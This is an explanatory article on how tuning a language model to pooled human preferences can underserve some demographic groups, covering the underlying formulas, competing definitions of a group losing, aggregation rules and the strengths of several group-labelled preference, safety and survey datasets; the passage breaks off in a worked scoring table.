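# Measuring which demographic groups lose when a language model is aligned to pooled human preferences

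## What it means for a group to lose

A large language model learns to write by predicting text, and its developers then tune it so that people like its answers better. The tuning depends on raters, the people whose ratings, choices or safety judgements are used to train or test a model. Typically, a rater sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Developers pool the choices of many raters and use them to tune a single model. This practice is called aggregated alignment. Everyone who uses the resulting model gets the same behaviour from it, even if they would have chosen differently.

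Raters often disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, was tuned on pooled human preferences. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Most comparisons got a label from only one contractor, so the data could not show where the others would have objected. The researchers warned that the average labeller may be the wrong target, and that for text about a minority group one might want to give members of that group more weight.

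Some disagreement in people's preferences comes from carelessness or passing taste, but some follows age, ethnicity, country or politics. In that case, one shared model can suit some demographic groups less well than others. Identifying those groups requires a definition of losing, and which groups lose under the same model can depend on the definition chosen.

### From comparisons to a tuned model

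The classic alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. Raters then compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers use those comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which predicts with a score how much people will like each response. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version.

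The link between choices and numbers is usually the Bradley–Terry formula. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same request, with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

so the difference between the two rewards equals the log odds of the choice. Equal rewards mean a coin flip, a difference of 1 means the first response wins about 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means about 88%. Training searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula is an assumption about people, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) starts from the worry that real comparison data may not have this structure.

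For the last step, write $\pi$ for the tuned model's distribution over responses and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model's. Developers maximise expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a measure of how far the first distribution has moved from the second. A small $\beta$ means a weak leash. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use the known exact solution to this problem, in which a response $y$ with reward $r(y)$ gets the probability

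$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$, the same for every response to a given request, only makes the probabilities sum to one. Their method, DPO, turns the equation around. It expresses the reward through the tuned model's own probabilities, puts that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where $Z$ cancels, and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning, but it aims at the same solution as RLHF. What the algebra implies for minorities holds for both.

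### Where the averaging happens

A group most often loses at the data stage. When developers pool comparisons without recording who made them, the pooled probability of preferring a response is the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) derives this average and shows that the ordinary reward-model loss fits exactly that. Suppose 80% of the feedback comes from a group in which 70% prefer the first response, and 20% from a group in which only 20% do. The pooled figure is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60, which doesn't show that the smaller group prefers the second response four to one.

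In one experiment with film reviews, Chakraborty and colleagues defined two groups by taste instead of demographics. The majority wanted positive sentiment, and the minority wanted brevity. A model tuned on a single pooled reward produced very positive text but did not meet the minority's preference for brevity. This result is more striking because the two preferences are compatible.

Developers can also keep the group labels, fit one reward model per group and average the rewards. The outcome can differ from pooling because strength of preference counts. Suppose the first response wins 65% of the large group's choices and 5% of the small group's, and each group's log odds measure how strongly it cares. With the groups weighted 0.8 and 0.2, the first response wins 53% of the pooled choices, so pooling gives it the higher reward. When the rewards are averaged instead, its advantage over the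 second response is 0.8 × 0.62 − 0.2 × 2.94, or about −0.09, so the second response earns the higher reward. Averaging is meaningful only if one unit of reward means the same thing in both groups, which comparisons alone do not guarantee.

A third possibility is to tune a separate model for each group and average the models' weights (their internal parameters). *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) mentions methods that combine rewards, parameters or whole policies (models seen as rules for producing responses). When rewards are averaged, the solution above implies that the tuned model's probabilities are proportional to a weighted geometric mean of the group-specific models' probabilities, provided those models share a starting model and a $\beta$. Averaging weights gives no such formula, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so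 one has to run the merged model to see what each group gets.

### How tuning enlarges a majority

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of 60% of raters who like direct answers and 40% who like careful caveats. The formulas imply that a model tuned on their pooled choices will neither be direct about 60% of the time nor be moderately direct all the time, though one might expect either.

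Take one request and two responses, and let $p$ be the share of pooled choices that favour the first. If the reward model fits the data exactly, the reward difference is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Dividing the exact solution for one response by that for the other removes $Z$ and leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

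If the starting model produces both responses equally often, the first factor is 1 and the tuned model's odds are the raters' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. With $p = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the tuned model produces the majority's response about 98% of the time.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the same relation and put the usual range of $\beta$ at 0.01 to 0.1. With an 80/20 split and $\beta = 0.1$, they calculate, the majority's response takes 99.9999% of outputs. At the bottom of that range even a 51/49 split becomes roughly 98/2. (Anyone checking these numbers against other papers should look at the notation first, since some authors write the penalty as $\beta^{-1}$, and then a large $\beta$ means a weak leash.)

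When the choice is between two distinct responses, tuning a model on pooled preferences makes it follow the larger group's preference almost entirely, rather than settle on a compromise between the groups. The "average user" Gârbacea describes, whose preferences match no real person particularly well, therefore captures only part of the effect of pooling.

The derivation assumes that there are only two responses, that the reward model reproduces the pooled choices perfectly, that training reaches the exact optimum, and that the starting model favors neither response. The result depends heavily on the last assumption. A starting model that gave the majority's response only 1.7% of the time would end up near 50% after the same tuning. One that began at 90/10 in the majority's favor would reach 93% even at $\beta = 1$, the setting at which an even start would have reproduced the raters' 60/40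 split. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, stress that the starting model passes on its bias through the KL penalty even if the reward model is perfect. They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the minority's preference almost disappears from the output.

Real training runs often stop before the optimum, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove its cause. Xiao and colleagues measured how far tuned models were from the distribution that their reward model implied. For Llama-2-7B, the divergence was 2.23 with standard RLHF and 1.57 with a penalty they designed to match preferences. For OPT-1.3B, it was 1.16 and 0.68. Both models are small and old, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how strongly a current commercial model amplifies the majority preference among its raters.

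Amplification isn't always a fault, either. Slocum and colleagues point out that some disagreement is random error, and amplifying the majority preference then cancels mistakes, as a vote would. Even when the disagreement is real, amplification raises average satisfaction. Suppose the 60% and the 40% each want only their own response, and a group's satisfaction is the share of outputs it wants. A model that split its outputs 60/40 would give the groups 0.60 and 0.40, for an average of 0.52 across people. The amplified model gives them 0.98 and 0.02, which raises the average to about 0.60, so reporting only the average would show an improvement and hide the smaller group's loss.

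### What a pooled reward ranks first

With more than two responses, the pooled reward model must rank them all in one order. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry reward learning on pooled data ranks responses by their Borda count, a score named after a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The ranking therefore depends on how often people prefer a response, and not directly on how much they care.

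Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If, hypothetically, each mention of the grant lowers satisfaction by 0.1 units for 80% of users and raises it by 1 unit for the other 20%, average satisfaction rises by 0.12, but 80% of users still prefer the response that leaves the grant out. Reward learning then pushes the chatbot to stop mentioning it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that a system that always deferred to the most intense preferences could serve extremists.

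They also prove that no learning procedure can always recover average satisfaction from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain why in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that treats alignment as a kind of voting. If two responses each win half of the comparisons, everyone may be indifferent, or two camps may hold strong and opposite views. A single comparison per person cannot distinguish these populations.

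An example from Zhong and colleagues shows what the missing group labels would have added. Half of a population values three responses A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Pooled comparisons come out at 50% for every pair, so all three responses tie, and a random choice among them may pick A or C, which gives half the people 0. Group labels would show that B gives everyone ½. All three responses also average ½, so selecting B requires both the labels and a rule that depends on how satisfaction is distributed.

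The Borda result is exact only if the true choice probabilities are known for all candidate responses and the reward model can score every response independently. In practice, a reward model scores all responses with one shared set of parameters, and Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a linear model of this sort can rank two responses the wrong way round even when every rater agrees about them. The Borda count also depends on which alternatives are in the data, so adding near-copies of one response can shift the scores of the rest. If developers first replace the individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice, the rule becomes Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests a response wins. "Behaves like a Borda count" is therefore a fair description of the general tendency, but not a reliable way to predict a particular model's rankings.

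### Four senses of losing

Let $s_g(\pi)$ be the average satisfaction of group $g$'s members with model $\pi$, on whatever scale a study uses. Members may differ in how satisfied they are.

In the simplest sense, a group loses when its score $s_g(\pi)$ falls below some standard. This definition doesn't require comparison with another group or model, but someone has to choose the standard, and a group whose members rate harshly will look badly served by every model.

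Most reports of bias instead use a gap, the difference $s_h(\pi) - s_g(\pi)$ between another group $h$ and the group in question, $g$. Gaps are easy to compute and explain, but making the better-served group worse off narrows a gap as effectively as helping the other group.

A group's shortfall is the difference between what it gets from the shared model and what it would get from the available model that is best for it. Chakraborty and colleagues use a similar measure called the alignment gap. This is the score that a model tuned only for one group would earn on that group's reward, minus the shared model's score on the same reward, with the KL penalty included in both. They prove a lower bound on the gap that increases as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the feedback shrinks. The shortfall's main weakness in practice is that it depends on which models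 are available. If nobody has trained a model with a certain group in mind, that group's measured shortfall may be close to zero only because every available model serves it equally badly.

Finally, a group can lose relative to the model before tuning, by $s_g(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - s_g(\pi)$. This difference measures what aggregated alignment did to the group, rather than what the group ended up with. In the amplification example, tuning alone reduced the minority's response from 50% of outputs to 2%. The starting model is not a neutral baseline, though, because it already has leanings from its training text.

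None of these definitions depends on group size. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) distinguishes a "reward minority", the group with the lowest reward, from a statistical minority, the group with the fewest people. The two are often the same group under pooling, but researchers have to check whether they are.

### Three rules applied to one choice

An aggregation rule turns several groups' preferences into one training target. The average rule maximises mean satisfaction, with groups weighted either by size or equally. The max-min rule maximises the satisfaction of the worst-off group. The Nash rule maximises the product of the groups' gains over a stated fallback, the outcome they would have had otherwise. Papers that borrow from welfare economics call these rules utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash welfare. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats them as members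 of one family of generalised means, with Nash between the other two. Training a language model with the max-min or Nash rule takes special algorithms, but either rule can be used to choose among finished models with only arithmetic.

Suppose a population has an 80% majority and a 20% minority, and a developer has three candidate policies. The table gives each group's satisfaction on a common scale from 0 to 1, the quantity each rule maximises (with the Nash fallback at zero), and each group's shortfall.

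| Policy | Majority | Minority | Size-weighted average | Product | Lowest group | Majority's shortfall | Minority's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

The size-weighted average picks A, the Nash rule picks B and max-min picks C. An average that counts both groups equally gives A 0.55, B 0.65 and C 0.62, and so picks B, so "the average rule" is an incomplete description without its weights. Compared with B, C gives each member of the majority 0.08 less and each member of the minority 0.02 more.

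Suppose the developer releases B. The minority has the lower level, 0.60 compared with the majority's 0.70. But the minority could have got at most 0.62 from any available model, so its shortfall is only 0.02. The majority could have got 0.90, so its shortfall is 0.20. An auditor could therefore correctly name the minority as the group that lost by comparing levels, or the majority by comparing shortfalls.

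Calculating the fall from the starting model also requires that model's scores for the two groups. If it scored 0.72 for the majority and 0.45 for the minority, then B lowered the majority's score by 0.02 and raised the minority's by 0.15. If it scored 0.50 for the majority and 0.61 for the minority, then B raised the majority's score by 0.20 and lowered the minority's by 0.01, so the minority is the group that lost.

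The Nash rule uses the same kind of baseline as its fallback, and the choice of fallback can change which policy wins. With a fallback of 0.68 for the majority and 0.10 for the minority, A has the largest product of gains, and C is excluded because it would leave the majority worse off than the fallback. With a fallback of 0.30 for the majority and 0.58 for the minority, A is excluded and C beats B. A developer can often get a particular answer from the Nash rule by choosing the fallback, so the fallback has to be reported with the result.

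## Choosing a dataset that records who gave each judgement

An auditor needs group-labelled data, meaning feedback or survey answers recorded with the demographic attributes of the person who gave them. Every definition of losing uses a group's satisfaction, and nobody can compute that without knowing who gave the feedback. Anthropic's HH, a large set of preference comparisons, is therefore unsuitable. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, list it as having 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters, with no breakdown by rater.

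The public datasets that meet this condition collect preferences between responses, safety ratings or survey answers, which measure different things. If someone asks a chatbot whether to move an elderly parent into a care home, a preference dataset would show which of two replies a rater liked better. A safety dataset would show whether the rater thought a reply could do harm, and a survey would show whether the respondent believes that children should look after their parents at home. One person can hold that belief firmly, still prefer the reply that recommends the care home because it is kind and practical, and consider both replies safe. A difference between a model's survey answers and a group's therefore doesn't show that the group dislikes the model's replies.

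### Preferences between responses

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. In late 2023 these people held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each participant first filled in a survey about age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, work and country, described their values in a few sentences, and wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave. The researchers then asked each participant to hold six conversations using prompts they chose themselves: two about anything, two about something important to the participant, and two about something that people in the participant's community or country disagree about.

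In the opening turn, up to four models answered the participant's prompt. The participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The highest-rated model then took over the conversation, and in every later turn the participant rated two responses from that model. Only the opening turns compare different models, so a study of which model suits a group should use those. They make up 8,011 of PRISM's 27,172 rated turns, or about 29%.

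The ratings record how strongly people prefer one response to another, which ordinary comparisons do not. But Kirk and colleagues warn that ratings are harder to compare between people than rankings are. An auditor can correct for some raters being harsher than others by turning each participant's ratings into a ranking, but this discards the information about strength.

PRISM supports claims about national populations only for the UK and the US. In each country, the researchers recruited a sample of at least 300 people matched to simplified census figures on age, ethnicity and gender, though some skew remained. They used these two samples to test how well a model chosen by one group suits everyone else. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 separate country studies, balanced by gender where possible. These studies have at most 900 participants in total, or about 27 per country on average,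 which is enough to support some claims about a world region but too few for claims about a single country such as Chile or Kenya.

Because participants chose their own prompts, almost no two of them judged the same responses. Kirk and colleagues did find clusters of near-identical prompts from different kinds of people, and opinions still differed within them. One cluster, "Does God exist?", had seven religious and seven irreligious participants, which is a small sample for comparing groups.

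Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues at Meta released, has much more overlap. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Raters saw four responses at a time and picked the best. Some of the opening prompts came from the researchers and some from the raters. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses, so disagreement on those prompts can't come from differences in topic. But a group that makes up a fifth of the raters would have only about two members among ten, so an auditor has to compare groups across many shared prompts at once.

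PRISM has the richer profiles and the numerical ratings, but Community Alignment records more conversations per rater, with a median of 26 compared with six in PRISM. Its raters also explained their choices in writing for 44% of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues built a subset of 2,215 Community Alignment raters that is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity within each of the five countries. They avoid calling it representative because they didn't match it on education or region.

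### Candidates too alike to disagree about

Choosing the right raters doesn't help if the responses they compare are all alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidates are secular, a religious rater can only pick the best-written secular reply, and nothing in the dataset shows that a religious option was missing. When two candidates are nearly identical, each group picks either one about half the time, so the gap between groups disappears and an auditor may mistake this for equal treatment.

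To find out how common the problem is, Zhang and colleagues compared what people prefer with what models produce. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples from the same five countries, 15,000 people in total. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing. Every prompt came with an ordinary response from Llama-3.3-70B and three hand-selected responses, one balanced and two from opposite ends of a value dimension. The researchers focused their analysis on two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy.

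In all five countries, a substantial share of participants fell into each of the four combinations of these values. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, score the responses on the same two dimensions. In English, almost all the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expression corner. Only 41% of the participants' scores matched or exceeded the lowest model scores on both dimensions. This test is fairly generous because it also counts people who were more secular or more individualistic than any model.

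The usual way to collect candidates is to sample several responses independently, with some randomness in the choice of words. On average across the models, a set of four such responses included a traditional one for only 15% of prompts and a survival one for 30%. More randomness didn't reliably help, because different words can express the same values. Showing raters more candidates would be slow. If every response had the same chance of being traditional, 15% coverage would mean a chance of about 4% per response, and a rater would need about 23 candidates to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one. The real number would be higher if some prompts almost never lead to a traditional response.

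As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of response in a set makes similar responses less likely. They did this by asking one model to write four responses at once and telling it that the responses should "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival response to 53%, though the instruction named neither value.

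The researchers also tested whether the extra variety in responses changes what a model can learn. Using PRISM's opening prompts, they built one dataset with independent samples from a single Llama model, one with PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and one with negatively correlated samples from Llama. GPT-4o chose whichever response was closer to a given value, and the researchers used those choices to steer or tune two Llama models by four standard methods. The fine-tuned models beat their untuned versions in about 70–90% of comparisons with the negatively correlated samples, but in only about half, the rate expected by chance, with either of the other datasets.

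GPT-4o replaced the human raters in this experiment and also judged the results, so the experiment isolates the effect of the candidates. It doesn't show that PRISM's participants agreed, or that PRISM hides every kind of disagreement. Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of models changed with the participants' region, and that refusals lowered ratings. These results suggest that a large gap between groups in PRISM is still informative, but that a small gap on a question of values is weak evidence that the groups want the same thing.

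The drawback of negatively correlated sampling for an audit is that deliberately varied candidates show what groups disagree about, but not how often the disagreement would come up in ordinary use. A gap measured on them may be wider than any that users of a real model would experience. Community Alignment partly addresses this by including an ordinary Llama response in each opening turn, alongside three candidates from negatively correlated sampling. The share of a group's members who pick the ordinary response is therefore a direct but crude measure of how well that model's default behaviour suits the group.

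### Many safety ratings of one conversation

A safety rating is a narrower judgement than a preference. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, at Google (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). It contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters read a conversation of up to five turns and judged the chatbot's last reply by answering "No", "Yes" or "Unsure" to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of safety policy.

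The dataset has two parts, DICES-990 and DICES-350. DICES-990 contains 990 conversations and 24 safety questions. Its 173 raters came from India and the US, and each rated only some of the conversations, giving every conversation 60–70 ratings. It is suited to comparing the two countries. DICES-350 contains 350 conversations and 16 safety questions, and all 123 of its raters were in the US. Aroyo and colleagues recruited them to compare age groups and ethnic groups. Every rater judged every conversation, so a difference between two groups in DICES-350 cannot arise because one group saw worse conversations.

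The researchers removed 19 of the 123 raters for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 36,400 overall judgements come from only 104 people: 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. The original plan was to have about ten people in each of 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity, but after filtering the average is fewer than eight. DICES-350 can show precisely how these raters disagree, but it gives a much less precise estimate of how, for example, young Asian Americans in general disagree with older white Americans.

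An auditor also has to look at how the overall label was calculated. Aroyo and colleagues counted a conversation as unsafe for a rater if that rater answered "Yes" to any safety question. A group that often objects to political content but rarely to anything else would therefore look more cautious about safety in general. The dataset includes the answers to each question, so anyone can check which ones account for a group's overall labels.

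DICES-350 also has an expert's safety label for every conversation, which makes it possible to see whose judgements an official label overrides. The researchers chose half of the DICES-350 conversations because they had previously been labelled unsafe, so the share that a group calls unsafe does not estimate how often its members would meet unsafe replies in daily life. Each rater judged a single reply to each conversation, so DICES cannot show which of two acceptable replies a group would prefer.

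### Survey answers

Survey datasets contain people's answers to opinion polls, but no chatbot responses. Researchers give a language model a multiple-choice question from a poll and compare the probability it assigns to each answer with the answers people gave.

OpinionQA, introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), contains 1,498 questions from 15 polls in the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. A typical poll had about 100 questions and thousands of respondents. Each respondent's answers come with demographic details and a survey weight that corrects for some kinds of people being over-represented in the sample. The researchers used these to compute the distribution of answers for the whole US population and for 60 groups, defined by attributes such as age, party and religion. All the questions are in English and all the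 groups are American.

GlobalOpinionQA covers many countries but doesn't break down answers by demographic group within each one. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, combined 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys with 353 from the World Values Survey, and recorded the share of each country's respondents who chose each answer. For example, when asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that national averages hide variation within countries, so a model could match a country's average well and still be far from the views of its rural or religious minority.

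Survey answers have a large advantage over the other two kinds of evidence because they don't depend on any model's output. Researchers can put the same questions to a model before and after tuning, or to a model that didn't exist at the time of the poll. This makes surveys an inexpensive way to measure how far a model's agreement with a group falls from that of the starting model. PRISM's ratings, by contrast, apply to responses that 21 models gave in 2023 under instructions to stay within about 50 words, and DICES's ratings apply to the replies of one early chatbot. To judge a new model with either dataset, an auditor has to recruit new raters or train a model to predict the original raters' judgements. Auditors can also use the existing ratings to test whether a reward model or an automatic safety filter agrees with each group.

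However, opinions are only indirect evidence of satisfaction. PRISM offers a small test, because its participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity in the survey, and again after each conversation as reasons for their choice of model. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the two sets of answers, though they note that differences between the tasks may partly explain this. If people's general statements about chatbots predict their reactions to responses so poorly, their views on gun control or immigration are unlikely to predict those reactions much better.

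Santurkar and colleagues describe OpinionQA as a probe and warn developers not to optimise for it indiscriminately, because a perfect match with public opinion may not be desirable. Durmus and colleagues add that the surveys weren't designed to test language models. A low score for a group is therefore a reason to investigate with preference data, but doesn't by itself show that the model's answers serve the group badly.

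### Data that a machine partly wrote

Collecting human preferences in many countries is expensive, so some researchers have used language models to supply the missing data. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Integrated Values Survey, in which 156,658 people in 92 countries answered questions about their values. The first release uses 2,000 of these respondents, 100 from each of 20 countries, chosen to match each country's population on sex, age and education.

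The researchers sorted the survey questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 that ask what people ought to do. For each person and each group of questions, they gave a language model the person's demographic profile and answers. The model wrote five everyday dilemmas, each with a response that fits the person's answers and one that goes against them. The researchers used a further prompt to expand the responses to the length of a normal chatbot reply. The result is about 500,000 artificial comparisons, all in English.

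Agarwal and colleagues checked how much information from the survey answers survived in the generated responses. For five of the countries, a simple classifier could identify a person's country from the survey answers 89% of the time and from the generated responses 78% of the time (guessing would give 20%). The spread of values within each country also stayed close to the original. This is good evidence that the comparisons retain differences between countries. However, the language model had each person's demographic profile when it wrote the responses, so some of the differences could come from stereotypes in the model about, say, older Japanese men. The researchers looked for stereotypes by hand and judged that the data reflected the survey answers.

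A more basic limitation is that none of the 2,000 people saw the responses that PLURAL records as theirs. In a separate study, Agarwal and colleagues showed people in India, Brazil and Japan the output of models tuned on PLURAL and asked which response was more typical of the country's values, not which one they preferred. PLURAL can therefore help train a model towards a country's values, or test whether a reward model favours one country's values over another's, but it can't show that people in a given country would be less satisfied with the shared model.

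Agarwal and colleagues criticise PRISM because over 65% of its participants are white and over 40% come from the UK or the US. They also object that PRISM and Community Alignment mostly capture preferences over generic chatbot responses, rather than the cultural values behind those preferences. The point about the sample is correct for comparisons between countries, and Kirk and colleagues say much the same about their own data. They knowingly accepted this imbalance because census-matched samples were available only for the UK and the US, and they wanted depth within a country as well as breadth across the world.

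The objection about values is less convincing given PRISM's purpose. Kirk and colleagues steered two-thirds of the requested conversations towards personal values or controversy, and they wanted to record how particular people react to particular responses. An auditor needs those reactions to tell whether a group is worse served, and PLURAL's design leaves them out. Zhang and colleagues offer better support for the objection, because their experiment suggests that PRISM's value-laden prompts often received responses that differed little in the values they expressed.

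Demo-SafetyBench relies much more on generated data, and none of its judgements come from people. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a test of how judgements of safety vary between demographic groups. One language model sorted prompts from DICES into 14 safety topics, and another wrote additional prompts to suit demographic profiles drawn at random, such as a college-educated Asian woman aged 18–25. Three more models then read each prompt together with a profile and scored how unsafe it was.

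Naseem and colleagues also treat each demographic profile in DICES as a property of the prompt, but the profiles describe the raters. They report that DICES contains 43,050 samples, which is the number of rows in DICES-350 (350 conversations times 123 raters). The whole of DICES has only 1,340 conversations of at most five turns each, far too few to supply 43,050 different prompts. The researchers most likely counted each rater's judgement of a conversation as a separate prompt and attached that rater's age, gender and ethnicity to it.

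The scores in Demo-SafetyBench therefore show how a model's safety judgement changes when a demographic label appears next to a prompt. This can be useful, because a model that rates the same question as riskier when it is labelled "aged 40+" may treat older users differently. But the scores are not evidence of what people over 40 consider unsafe. The reported reliability of 0.87 for GPT-4o isn't such evidence either, because it measures how consistently the model scores prompts within a topic, not whether any group of people would agree.

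### Matching the dataset to the question

The table shows what each dataset can contribute. Two of the datasets are partly or wholly generated, so their record counts are a poor guide to how much human evidence they contain.

| Dataset | What it records | People | Size | People per item | Question about losing it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Ratings of responses, 1–100 | 1,500 from 75 countries | 8,011 conversations, 27,172 rated turns | Usually 1 | Which of 21 models suits a group best, and how large is its shortfall with another? |
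| Community Alignment | Best of four responses | 3,603 in 5 countries | 233,319 comparisons | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Whose choices does a pooled preference go against? |
| DICES-990 | 24 safety questions | 173 in India and the US | 990 conversations | 60–70 | Which country's safety judgements does a pooled label override? |
| DICES-350 | 16 safety questions | 123 in the US, 104 after filtering | 350 conversations | 104 after filtering | Which US age, gender or ethnic group's safety judgements does a label override? |
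| OpinionQA | Survey answers | US respondents in 60 groups | 1,498 questions | Typically thousands | Which US groups' opinions are furthest from the model's, before and after tuning? |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Survey answers averaged by country | Respondents in many countries | 2,556 questions | Varies by country | Which countries' average opinions are furthest from the model's? |
| PLURAL | Machine-written comparisons based on survey answers | 2,000 in 20 countries | About 500,000 comparisons | 1 survey respondent, who never saw the item | Which countries' values does a reward model rank lower? |
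| Demo-SafetyBench | Safety scores from three language models | None | 43,050 prompts | 0 | None about people |

It is safest to write down the claim before looking at the data, including the group, the population it belongs to and the sense in which it loses. In a suitable dataset, members of that group gave the kind of judgement the claim is about themselves, on items that members of other groups also judged. The claim "Black Americans are less satisfied with this model's answers than white Americans" requires preferences or ratings from both groups on shared or closely matched prompts, so neither OpinionQA nor DICES is suitable. For "a single safety label overrides the judgement of Indian raters", DICES-990 is a good choice, but PRISM is not.

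When no dataset meets every condition, it is better to make a weaker claim that the data support. An auditor who has only survey answers can report that a model's opinions are further from one group's than from another's. One who has PRISM but too few participants from Nigeria can report on Africa as a region, or recruit more Nigerians. For a claim about a newly released model, new judgements from the groups concerned are the most direct evidence. Existing datasets are then most useful for choosing which prompts and groups to include.

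## Scoring how closely a model's opinions match each group's

An auditor with survey data can compare a model's answer probabilities with a group's answers and summarize the comparison as a number from 0 to 1, called the group's opinion-alignment score. The calculation takes minutes, but it is much harder to tell whether a difference between two groups' scores reflects the content of the model's answers or just the way models handle multiple-choice questions.

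### From a survey question to a score

Most later studies follow the OpinionQA procedure of Santurkar and colleagues, who wrote each poll question as a multiple-choice item with lettered options. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The researchers kept only the probabilities of the option letters and rescaled them to sum to one. If a model gives A 0.32, B 0.24, C 0.16 and D 0.08, and spreads the other 0.20 over unrelated tokens, its answer distribution is (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1).

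Most survey options have an order, such as from "A great deal" to "Not at all". Suppose everyone in a group answers "A great deal". A model that always picks "A fair amount" is closer to them than one that always picks "Not at all", but the KL divergence and similar measures treat both models as equally wrong. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance. They numbered the options from 1 to $N$ and calculated the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving all the probability by one option costs 1. The largest possible distance is $N-1$, when the model and the group sit at opposite ends of the scale. For a set of questions $Q$, the score of model $m$ with group $g$ is

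$$A(m, g) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W\big(D_m(q),\, D_g(q)\big)}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

where $D_m(q)$ and $D_g(q)$ are their answer distributions and $W$ is the distance between them.

Some options have no natural place on the scale. Santurkar and colleagues left refusals out of the score and compared them separately. They placed a final hedging option, such as "Neither", at the average of the other options' numbers. For questions whose answers have no order, researchers often use a Jensen–Shannon measure, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. The measures give different numbers for the same pair of distributions, so a score of 0.85 on one can't be compared with a score of 0.80 on another.

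### A four-option example

The table applies the formula to one question, two groups and three possible models.

| Who answers | A | B | C | D | Score with group 1 | Score with group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
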